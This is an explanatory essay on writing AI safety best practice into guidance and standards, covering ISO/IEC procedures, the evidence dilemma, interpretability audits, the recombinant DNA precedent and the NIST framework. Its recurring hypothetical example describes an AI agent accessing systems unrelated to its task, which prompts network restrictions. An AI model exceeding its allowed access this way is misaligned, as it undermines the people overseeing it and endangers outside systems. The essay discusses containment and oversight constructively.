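# Writing down best practice for reducing AI risk while the technology is still changing

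## From working habit to formal standard: the kinds of document

Reducing the risks of advanced AI depends partly on practical knowledge. The companies that build the most capable models, and the outside groups and government institutes that test them, have learned how to look for dangerous abilities before release and how to keep AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) out of systems they should not access. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, research papers and company procedures. Since 2022, government agencies, universities, industry groups and standards organisations have tried to turn it into written guidance that others can follow, while the technology keeps changing.

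Best practice here means a way of doing something that informed people currently consider the most suitable, whether or not anyone has measured its effect. Codification means writing this knowledge down so that others can apply it. The resulting texts differ greatly in force, but nearly all of them are called "standards". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) notes that people who agree on the need for AI standards often mean different things by the term.

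### One rule in five forms

In a hypothetical case, engineers at an AI company notice that an agent with an open internet connection sometimes accesses systems unrelated to its task. They start running each agent in a closed environment that can reach only the addresses its task needs. At this point the practice is a habit. New staff learn it by watching others, and it may lapse when the people who started it leave.

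A government institute hears about the habit and publishes a recommendation that developers should limit an agent's network access to the addresses its task requires. Later, a group of companies signs a code of practice in which each commits to do this for every agent that can run code. A standards body then adopts a requirement that the organisation shall block every outgoing connection from the agent except those on a documented list. Finally, a legislature passes an act that obliges developers to restrict network access and lets a regulator fine those who don't. The engineering idea stays much the same, but each document has different authors and different consequences.

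| Form | Who writes it | Who agrees to it | What follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company habit or procedure | Engineers and managers | Nobody outside the company | Whatever the managers decide; outsiders may never know |
| Recommendation in published guidance | Government institutes, universities, non-profits, industry groups | The authors; readers can take it or leave it | No penalty, though customers may ask why |
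| Commitment in a code of practice | Industry, often together with a government | The companies that sign | Damage to reputation; where a law recognises the code, the company has to prove compliance some other way |
| Requirement in a formal standard | Experts on a standards body's committee | National delegations, by consensus and vote | The company cannot claim conformity, and may lose a certificate or a contract |
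| Legal duty | Legislature or regulator | The legislature; the company's consent is irrelevant | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

Lawyers call the last row hard law and most of the rest soft law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts standards, certifications, codes of conduct and statements of principle as soft law, and notes that companies, non-profits and standards organisations tend to write them. Governments write soft law too. The AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024 publish guidelines for industry but have no regulatory powers, as *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) points out.

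A text can move from one row to another without any change to its wording. The two largest makers of formal standards for AI are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. ISO/IEC (2021) state in their drafting rules that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that a law or contract can create the obligation by referring to it. For example, a bank buying an AI system can require the supplier to follow a standard by writing it into the purchase contract. The European Union has its own version, the harmonised standard. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

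There are now more of these documents than most companies can read. Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and report that firms are unsure which ones they should follow.

### Shall, should and may

In a standard, the verb determines how binding a sentence is. ISO/IEC reserve "shall" for requirements, which anyone claiming conformity must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. This is close to the definition of best practice above. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as national legislation or a law of nature. The rulebook's example is that fish must maintain a balance of salt and water in their bodies.

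A clause on network access might use four of these verbs. The organisation *shall* block every outgoing connection that is not on the documented list. It *should* keep the list as short as the task allows. It *may* enforce the list with a firewall or a proxy server. An agent with open access *can* reach other people's systems. An auditor would check the *shall* sentence and could fail the organisation on it, but would at most ask a question about the *should* sentence.

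"Shall" in a standard is also weaker than "shall" in a statute, because a standard binds only those who want to say that they meet it. Even so, writing for KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standards work, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) urged committees to decide whether each requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving it out if it isn't.

Every requirement in an ISO or IEC standard must also be objectively verifiable. The rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they forbid a committee to specify a product's reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. A committee can require a list of permitted addresses, because an auditor can try to connect to one that is not on it. It could not require that an agent be "adequately isolated", and it could require that a model never deceive its users only if it had a test for that. Where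 no test exists, the committee can only make recommendations or set requirements for the process that a company follows.

ISO/IEC also ask committees to specify performance rather than design wherever possible. In their example, a standard for a table should state the loads the table must withstand and leave open whether it has four wooden legs. This approach is attractive for a fast-moving technology, since a rule about what an agent must not be able to reach will outlast a rule about a particular brand of firewall. But performance requirements can call for long and expensive tests, as ISO/IEC acknowledge in the same rules.

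### How ISO and IEC make a standard

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC run jointly. ISO dates the committee's creation to 2017, and the American standards institute ANSI provides its secretariat. SC 42 follows the rulebook published in January (ISO/IEC, 2026), the first that the two organisations share in full. The most important votes are those of the "P-members", the national bodies that have signed up to participate actively.

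A subject can begin with an optional preliminary stage, intended among other things for technologies that are not yet mature. It lapses after 24 months if nobody has turned it into a proposal. The regular stages are these:

1. **Proposal.** A national body or another entitled party submits a proposal, with a first draft or at least an outline. P-members vote for 12 weeks, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting have to approve, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, have to nominate experts to do the work.
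2. **Working draft.** The experts write the text in a working group until they reach consensus among themselves. This stage has no fixed length.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment for eight to 16 weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment. It repeats the round until the chair finds consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies vote for 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.
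5. **Approval.** National bodies vote on the final draft for six weeks, under the same thresholds. Nobody can make technical changes any more.
6. **Publication.** The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks.

Consensus here means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether opposition counts as sustained. They must try to resolve it but can proceed if they fail. Objectors can appeal but have no veto.

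If every ballot succeeds at the first attempt and runs for its default period, voting and comment take 38 weeks, not counting the time for writing, answering comments and editing. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage 36 months after entering the work programme, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year. The 36 months start only once members have accepted the proposal. Under these rules, a subject could stay in the system for more than six years before its final vote, counting the preliminary stage, the first ballot and the extension.

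ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging (the records a system keeps of events during operation), illustrates the ordinary pace. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24970*, the project entered the work programme on 15 March 2024. The enquiry vote on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), opened 20 months later, on 18 November 2025, and closed on 10 February 2026. In early June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the text had just become a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still listed it as a final draft in September 2026, two and a half years after the start and comfortably within the project's time limit.

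### Quicker documents, and what happens afterwards

A committee can publish a lighter document, such as a technical specification, when it cannot wait for a subject to finish developing or when a draft lacks the support to become a full standard. A technical specification can contain requirements. After the working draft, it needs only a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot. Competing specifications on the same subject can coexist.

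The publicly available specification is even quicker. ISO and IEC reserve it for urgent market needs, and approval takes only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. A committee can write one itself or adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, in which case the chair can start the ballot without a prior vote. Adoption is probably the quickest way to turn outside guidance into an ISO or IEC document, because the drafting is already done. (The US standards agency NIST has tried to save time at the start of the process by giving committees a full "zero draft" to work from.) A publicly available specification lasts six years at most, after which it lapses unless the committee has converted it into another type of document. Technical reports, another document type, contain only information, with no requirements or recommendations.

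Every document carries a "stability date", the year until which users can expect the text to stay as it is. For the first edition of a standard, ISO and IEC allow five years at most. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard, and a confirmation can last up to 12 more years. A committee can start a revision whenever it sees the need, even while the current edition is still at the enquiry stage, but the revision is a new project and goes through drafting and voting again. The rules allow quick corrections for mistakes, but expressly not for information that has gone out of date.

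### Organising the work, or specifying the result

Standards also differ in subject. Fort, borrowing a classification from Ostmann and Thomas, lists five types: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. Fort found that, up to 2024, standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology and were moving on to management, with more still to do on measurement and testing.

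The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. IEC (2023) published it on 18 December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation governs its work on AI. The organisation plans, carries out the plan, checks the results and acts on what it finds. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing risks and opportunities across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

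An auditor for 42001 would check that the company had assessed the risks of its agents, decided how to treat them, and confirmed that the treatment was in place. The standard does not fix which addresses an agent like the one in the example may reach, so two companies with different network rules could both hold a certificate. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received one in January 2025. Such a certificate is evidence about how a company runs its affairs, and only indirectly about any one model.

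ISO/IEC 23894, which Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates to February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks but, unlike 42001, sets no requirements to certify against. The logging standard differs from both because it sets requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, so an assessor would examine the system as well as the organisation around it.

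The table shows the status of the main documents in June 2026, according to ISO's list of the committee's work. Only the logging entry shows a later status. The years of publication come from LVS's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a Latvian register.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Concepts and terminology | Published 2022; amendment on generative AI past its enquiry vote |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | Published 2023 |
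| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify against 42001 | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Final draft (September 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Final draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on risks in generative AI | Committee draft |
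| ISO/IEC 42003 | Guidance on implementing 42001 | New project |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data elements for reporting AI incidents | New project |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | New project |

The first edition of 42001 remains current. BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee that mirrors this work, marks the British edition as withdrawn in March 2026, but this appears to reflect only a change of label. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, shows that European standards bodies adopted the same text that spring. No title on ISO's list contains the word "agent" or "frontier". The published documents cover organisation, vocabulary and data quality fairly thoroughly, but red teaming, on which developers of the most capable models rely heavily, has only just become a project.

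### What makes guidance actionable

None of these forms guarantees that a reader will know what to do. Guidance is actionable when it specifies who should act, what they should do, when they should do it, and what evidence would let someone else check that they did.

The rule "Network access for AI agents should be appropriately limited" is too vague to use. It doesn't specify whether the developer or the customer does the limiting, what counts as appropriate, whether the limits must be in place before testing or only before release, or what record to keep. A usable version might read: "Before an agent that can execute code runs for the first time, the team operating it blocks all outgoing connections except those on a list that the head of security has signed, tries to reach an address that is not on the list, and files the result." This version is longer and less elegant, but someone outside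 the team could check in an afternoon whether it had been followed.

Guidance can be actionable whether or not it is binding. A recommendation that nobody has to follow can have all four parts, while a statute that obliges developers to take "reasonable" precautions may lack most of them until a regulator, a court or a standard fills them in. The ISO and IEC rule on verifiability makes formal requirements more actionable, but it applies to "shall" statements and not to "should" statements, which make up much of AI guidance.

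An actionable instruction is not necessarily a good one. The team in the example could file a perfect test result even if its list of addresses included a public file-sharing site, through which the agent could send out anything. The four parts let an outsider check whether the team followed the instruction, but different evidence is needed to tell whether following it lowers the risk.

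## The case for writing guidance now and the case for waiting

Nobody yet has good evidence of how much most measures against severe AI risks reduce those risks. People considering writing guidance can record what informed practitioners currently believe or wait until researchers know more, and companies keep releasing models either way.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on incomplete evidence, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks.

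Choosing between writing guidance now and waiting is hard because scientific understanding has gaps and access to information is unequal. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Companies also withhold much of what they know, including what data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Waiting alone doesn't solve this, because outsiders could wait years for evidence that a company already has.

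In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) put more weight on how fast AI changes. Because of this speed, they argue, a premature response can entrench a policy that doesn't work, while a late one can leave people unprotected. They think a government can ease this dilemma by having companies disclose evidence about risks, which can inform later laws. California's frontier AI law, the report's main subject, requires such disclosure.

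Both reports are about public policy, where mistakes are hard to undo. Mistakes in voluntary guidance do less harm, because readers can ignore it and its writers can replace it within weeks. The same mistakes do more harm when a large customer, a standards body or a legislature adopts the guidance, and its writers usually have no say in that.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. According to a later law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance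 Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technical change. It uses both to explain why there are so many AI policy proposals and why they are so hard to evaluate.

In Collingridge's version of the argument, waiting exposes people to harm and also lets habits become harder to change. A company that has tested its models one way for three years has trained staff, bought tools and signed contracts around that method, and will be reluctant to switch to a better one.

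*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that scholars cite the dilemma far more readily than they engage with Collingridge's answer to it. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning that people can discover their mistakes and reverse them cheaply. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His advice included keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that still perform tolerably when someone has made an error, and making experts less dogmatic. If corrigibility is the test, an early text can be acceptable even if parts of it are wrong, provided its writers look for the errors and can correct them quickly.

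### What early writing gains

Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, as the Carnegie report acknowledges, and a good deal of it probably exists only as habit and conversation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes the same problem among researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. They share corrections, failed replications and warnings in forum comments, chat servers and private messages. Newcomers rarely find them there, and if a server is deleted, its contents are lost. Written guidance would make some of this knowledge available for others to use.

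Companies have legitimate reasons not to share the most valuable parts of their practices. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive position and the security of the models. These reasons limit what early guidance can contain, but they are a weak argument for delay because they will still apply in three years.

Meanwhile, newcomers repeat mistakes that others already understand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. In some of these trials, people in the comparison group use AI anyway, the developer updates the model halfway through, or there are too few participants to detect an effect. Medicine, psychology and economics have long dealt with similar problems, and the guidelines adapt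 many of their solutions. Researchers can write guidance that borrows from older fields before the science of AI is settled.

The same paper shows what happens when organizations don't share definitions. The research institute RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute uses it for the help AI could give bad actors attempting harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. A policymaker who combined their findings about uplift would be mixing measurements of different things.

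MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, says standards that refer to open tests help small companies, because a start-up can use the same tests as a large developer. It also says that standards codify "minimum acceptable practice". But a written minimum mostly helps companies that are behind, while the most severe risks tend to appear first in the models of leading companies, whose staff may have supplied the guidance. Still, the two or three best-known companies are not the only ones that need guidance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and it is unlikely that all 12 test equally well.

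Writing a practice down also lets outsiders criticize it. They can't point out the gaps in a company's rule about agents' network access, for example, if the rule is only an internal habit. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a model's risks are acceptable. Nobody could build one without first writing down what the decision should be based on.

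Finally, standards bodies need something to start from, even if it is only an outline. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) includes guidelines in the groundwork that usually has to exist before a committee can begin. If careful authors have published nothing, a committee or legislature in a hurry will use whatever text it can find.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, offer two precedents from insurance. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to address the new hazards of electricity. Later, the Closed Claims Project pooled data on medical malpractice and turned them into best practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. The second precedent weakens the case for writing guidance early, because those practices came from harm that had already happened. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers cannot rely on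 past losses alone. By their figures, the length of the tasks that agents complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so loss records will always describe older and weaker systems. They want insurers to rely on tests of current systems as well, which makes sense only if the tests predict losses.

### What early writing can spoil

The most serious objection to writing guidance now is that a weak practice may become permanent. NIST warned in its plan that a standard written ahead of the science may be unhelpful, counterproductive or even technically incoherent. Such a standard is hard to remove because customers write it into contracts, auditors train on it, and an ISO or IEC committee can confirm it unchanged at review.

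NIST sorted topics by how ready they were for standards, rather than concluding that everyone should wait. It judged terminology, risk management and some testing methods the most ready. Datasets for testing needed more scientific work, and interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, needed far more. NIST also thought that red teaming might need further study before it could be standardised. Letting the timing depend on the topic is a sensible reply to the objection, but it protects formal standards better than guidance, because a legislature can adopt a tentative recommendation as if it were settled. Authors can reduce that danger by stating how confident they are in each recommendation and what finding would make them withdraw it.

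A checklist can also create false assurance. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. Both versions would have passed a checklist that required only benchmark results. The item "red teaming completed" would be no better, because the outcome of red teaming depends on who attacks the model, for how many rounds and with which tools.

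Lan and colleagues anticipate this problem and want people to treat guidelines as one consideration among many. That is good advice for a researcher, but a hospital's purchasing department may well look only at whether the product passed. It would help more if the checklist recorded the conditions of each test, so that a reader could see, for example, that three people attacked the model for two days without access to its tools. Waiting doesn't remove false assurance either, because without a checklist customers have only the company's own statement that the model is safe.

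Early authors may also favour their own methods. The people who know enough to write guidance often work for companies that will have to follow it, or that sell something related to it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, for instance, has a lead author who works for a company that insures AI systems, and it recommends that insurers take a customer's audits against AI standards into account. The recommendation may be sound, but readers should know about the author's commercial interest. Sometimes the preference is only a matter of taste. The guidelines for randomised trials set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05, and other statisticians would have chosen differently.

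The usual ways to keep guidance from favouring incumbents are open comment, a wide range of authors and requirements that specify a result rather than a method. These work imperfectly, since large companies can afford to comment on everything. But delay would probably favour incumbents even more, because without guidance the largest developers' methods become the default and nobody else gets a chance to object.

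### Detail against lifespan

The remaining objection is that the text goes out of date. How quickly this happens depends mostly on how precise it is.

A precise number can go out of date within months, as scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

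Suppose that an institute had published this recommendation in April: "Developers should arrange outside testing for any model that scores above 20% on ARC-AGI-3." In spring it would have applied to no model, whatever else the models could do. By November it would have applied to both of these models, and developers could not have used it to decide which needed more scrutiny. With a threshold of 75%, the institute would have had to specify the setup as well as the score, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but below 75% on the other. Scores rose this much in about eight months, roughly as long as the 38 weeks that ISO and IEC need for ballots and comments alone.

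Drafters have met the same problem outside benchmarks. Some current rules apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not capture. A fixed threshold therefore becomes a worse indication of what a model can do.

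Vague wording avoids all this. A recommendation to test "in line with the state of the art" will be as valid in ten years as it is today, because its meaning shifts with the technology. The trouble is that a reader has to know the state of the art already, and guidance exists to supply that knowledge. A company and its auditor could also disagree about it in good faith, with nothing in the text to settle the matter. Most drafters end up somewhere between the extremes, as in these versions of the institute's recommendation:

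| When should a developer arrange outside testing? | How much it guides a reader | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| When the model scores above 20% on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Fully | Months |
| When it beats every earlier model on any test from a published list | Fully, if the list is current | As long as somebody maintains the list |
| When it can do something dangerous that no earlier model could | Partly; developers will judge differently | Years |
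| When the state of the art calls for it | Hardly at all | Indefinitely |

The second version is attractive because it separates the purpose, which changes slowly, from the list of tests, which changes fast. But someone has to keep watching for tests that have become "saturated", meaning that many models score close to the maximum, and replace them before developers start to rely on meaningless results. One group has tried revising a whole standard every quarter. An institution with money for one report and none for upkeep would do better to choose the third version and accept some arguments over its meaning.

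### The dispute over interpretability guidelines

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop guidelines for auditing its experiments, and they answer the objections that it is too early and that the field moves too fast. They start from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly right, but nobody could compare their results directly because the methods differed.

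One proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism. The community would turn recurring lessons into short guidelines that anyone could challenge and professional auditors could use. The guidelines would set minimum requirements and leave the rest to the researcher.

A hypothetical audit illustrates what they mean. A model reads short descriptions of patients and labels some as urgent because they suggest a heart attack. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible by using activation patching. They ran the model on a text without the key symptoms, restored a single component's internal activity to what it was with the full text, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned.

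effect of component *k* = *F*(altered text, with *k* restored) − *F*(altered text)

The results depend on the measure *F*, which in the example was the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose the model at first gives 20% to "urgent", 20% to "non-urgent" and 60% to other words, and after patching gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model is no closer to choosing it over "non-urgent". A better measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "urgent" minus its raw score for "non-urgent". This difference is zero both before and after patching. When the auditors recompute the results this way, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one. They reject the study for clinical use, although the rest of its design was sound. An experienced researcher might spot this problem in minutes, but an outsider would need a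 guideline to know where to look.

Critics say the field is too young and that formal rules would discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to start a process of drafting and revision rather than impose a finished framework. Early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree. If everyone waits, the research may become too large and varied to organise.

This answer holds for drafts that researchers use among themselves, but not for hospitals and regulators, whose need for reliable findings is a large part of the argument for the proposal. Lan and colleagues partly concede this when they write that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. NIST put interpretability among the least mature topics in 2024. Some of the research that Lan and colleagues cite suggests that several different explanations can fit the same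 behaviour equally well. If so, auditors can use a guideline to catch bad experiments, but not to determine which of the surviving explanations is true. One of the paper's precedents, MIAME, is more modest. It is a set of rules from 2001 that specifies the minimum researchers have to report for a type of genetics experiment. Interpretability could probably support rules of that kind now.

The other objection is that new techniques will replace the current ones and make guidelines for them useless. Lan and colleagues answer that general approaches such as activation patching are unlikely to go away, just as good programming habits have outlived many programming tools.

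That is only partly convincing. The study they cite for activation patching dates from 2022, and four years is a short record for a method that is supposed to last. Many of the pitfalls in their tables come from papers published in 2024 and 2025. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a model's internal activity into readable features, but researchers have found that they can produce different features when training begins from different random values. Advice about specific techniques will need frequent revision. The broader checks would last because they come from experimental science and don't depend on any one technique. They include trying the method on a network with random weights, reporting the cases where it fails, and testing on data that wasn't used to form the hypothesis.

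For the more specific advice, the proposal's better answer to the objection is its "living documents", pages the community can change at any time. Lan and colleagues admit they have not yet recruited the users who would have to maintain these pages.

### A case with a known outcome: recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, after learning to combine DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a small group called for a worldwide pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with provisional safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. As Talbot (1983) explains, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (the laboratory and its equipment) and a level of biological containment (organisms unlikely to survive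 outside the laboratory).

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were mostly worded with "should" according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time. Funding gave the guidelines force. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most of the research money was federal and that researchers knew they could lose it. After Martin Cline tried recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation in 1980, NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

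This case supports both writing guidance early and waiting. By 1976 the voluntary agreements from Asilomar were weakening, and Fredrickson thought that the public and the scientists were better off with written guidelines than without them. But the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The guidelines needed revision within six months but contained no procedure for it. NIH released a revised version in December 1978, which took effect in January 1979, 30 months after the first. It exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and added a procedure for making changes. Further relaxations followed in the early 1980s. Walters considers the missing procedure a bigger problem than the initial strictness, and estimates that the episode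 set research back by two or three years at most. British scientists had chosen minimum rules that would develop case by case, while the Americans wrote an extensive code.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Private companies pay for frontier models, so no agency can enforce guidance by withholding grants. Even in the 1970s this method did not cover industry, and companies such as Genentech submitted proposals voluntarily. Biologists also learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared, so revising the rules late delayed their research. AI models keep gaining abilities, so a late revision can leave a rule too weak for the models it covers. AI also changes much more in 30 months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to over 70% in less than 10 months.

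## Berkeley's guidance on severe risks and the NIST risk management framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes a procedure for changing it, which the first US guidelines on recombinant DNA lacked. NIST promised a formal review no later than 2028 and numbers the versions so that only a major revision changes the first digit.

The NIST framework is voluntary and covers every kind of AI. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it also needed specific advice on catastrophic risks. They drafted some for NIST in 2022 and later published a longer supplement for developers of the most capable models. They also published their criteria for choosing topics, which few guidance documents include.

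### Four functions for every kind of AI

Congress called for the framework in an act of 2020. NIST then spent 18 months on it and published two drafts for comment. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to the web edition, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The text divides risk management into four functions:

| Function | What it covers | One of its intended outcomes |
|---|---|---|
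| Govern | Policies, roles and responsibilities | Staff know who does which risk work, and a document records it (Govern 2.1) |
| Map | Identifying risks in the setting where people will use the system | The organisation has decided and documented how much risk it tolerates (Map 1.5) |
| Measure | Assessing the identified risks | The organisation has chosen methods, starting with the most significant risks, and has recorded what it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1) |
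| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks | The organisation has decided whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) |

A company preparing to run a coding agent might use the framework's four functions like this. Under Govern, it decides who can stop the agent. Under Map, it writes down where the agent will run and which outside systems it could damage. Under Measure, it tests whether the agent can reach those systems. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead and with what restrictions. Govern applies to all the company's AI work, while the other three can be repeated for each system.

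NIST worded the parts of each function as outcomes rather than instructions. One outcome is that the organisation has "mechanisms" for keeping an inventory of its AI systems. A companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests ways to achieve the outcomes. For the inventory, NIST recommends policies that make a specific person or team responsible for it, define which models belong in it and list what to record about each. An auditor could check all of these, but the playbook, like the framework, is voluntary.

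NIST kept the framework general so that organisations of any size and in any sector could use it. A hospital buying a scheduling tool and a company training a frontier model therefore start from the same list. NIST also declined to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because this depends on the use, the law and the organisation's own priorities. It could not have prescribed much measurement either because, as it acknowledged, experts had not agreed on reliable methods.

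This generality has a drawback. NIST conceded that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not settled how much risk is tolerable, and they have not settled this for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

In its one strong sentence about catastrophic risks, the NIST framework says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and the sentence doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before work should stop. Readers could therefore disagree about whether every frontier developer should stop now or none has to.

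NIST is now revising the framework, and on 9 December 2026 it released a draft of "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment (NIST, 2026). (US federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, without implying a particular level of capability.) The new number signals a major revision, though the artwork published with the draft still shows the same four functions. Version 1.0 remains the completed text until NIST finishes the new version, after which it plans to update the playbook.

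### Ten criteria for a usable recommendation

In June 2022, seven months before version 1.0 of the framework came out, Berkeley researchers offered NIST text that it could insert, in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). NIST's drafts so far had mostly discussed catastrophic risks as a challenge. NIST had shown that it was open to addressing them, but it wanted actionable guidance and had limited resources to write any.

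The Berkeley researchers knew that the resulting guidance would be voluntary. They expected it to gain some force anyway, because insurers or courts might treat reasonable use of NIST's guidance as evidence that a company had taken due care. NIST's older, voluntary Cybersecurity Framework is already used this way.

Barrett and colleagues set ten criteria for recommending a passage for version 1.0:

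1. It is actionable and clear. Reviewers and test users can understand it and use it easily, and it does not impose unreasonable costs or hold back beneficial uses of AI.
2. It draws on specific best practices and on sources that readers can look up. Important outside reviewers, such as the US National Academies, would probably accept them.
3. It fits into enterprise risk management, the general process with which many businesses and agencies already handle their risks.
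4. It works at the main stages of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.
5. It is compatible with existing standards and regulations. The authors compared their text with documents from NIST, ISO and the United Nations, among others, and with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft.
6. It is measurable, or at least documentable. If nobody can measure a risk yet, someone can still check whether the organisation followed a process for dealing with it.
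7. It is small and tractable. The authors can draft and revise it with little help, and reviewers do not need long to test it.
8. It is modular, so that if one idea fails the others remain usable.
9. It has little downside. People should be able to use it appropriately for the next ten years, and they are unlikely to use or misuse it in ways that do more harm than good.
10. It helps NIST do what Congress asked of it, which included providing ways to assess whether AI systems are trustworthy and to mitigate their risks.

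The sixth criterion is probably the most useful to anyone writing guidance before the evidence is complete. An auditor can review a record of how a company looked for dangerous abilities even if nobody can say how likely a disaster is. But a company can document its search perfectly and still miss a dangerous ability.

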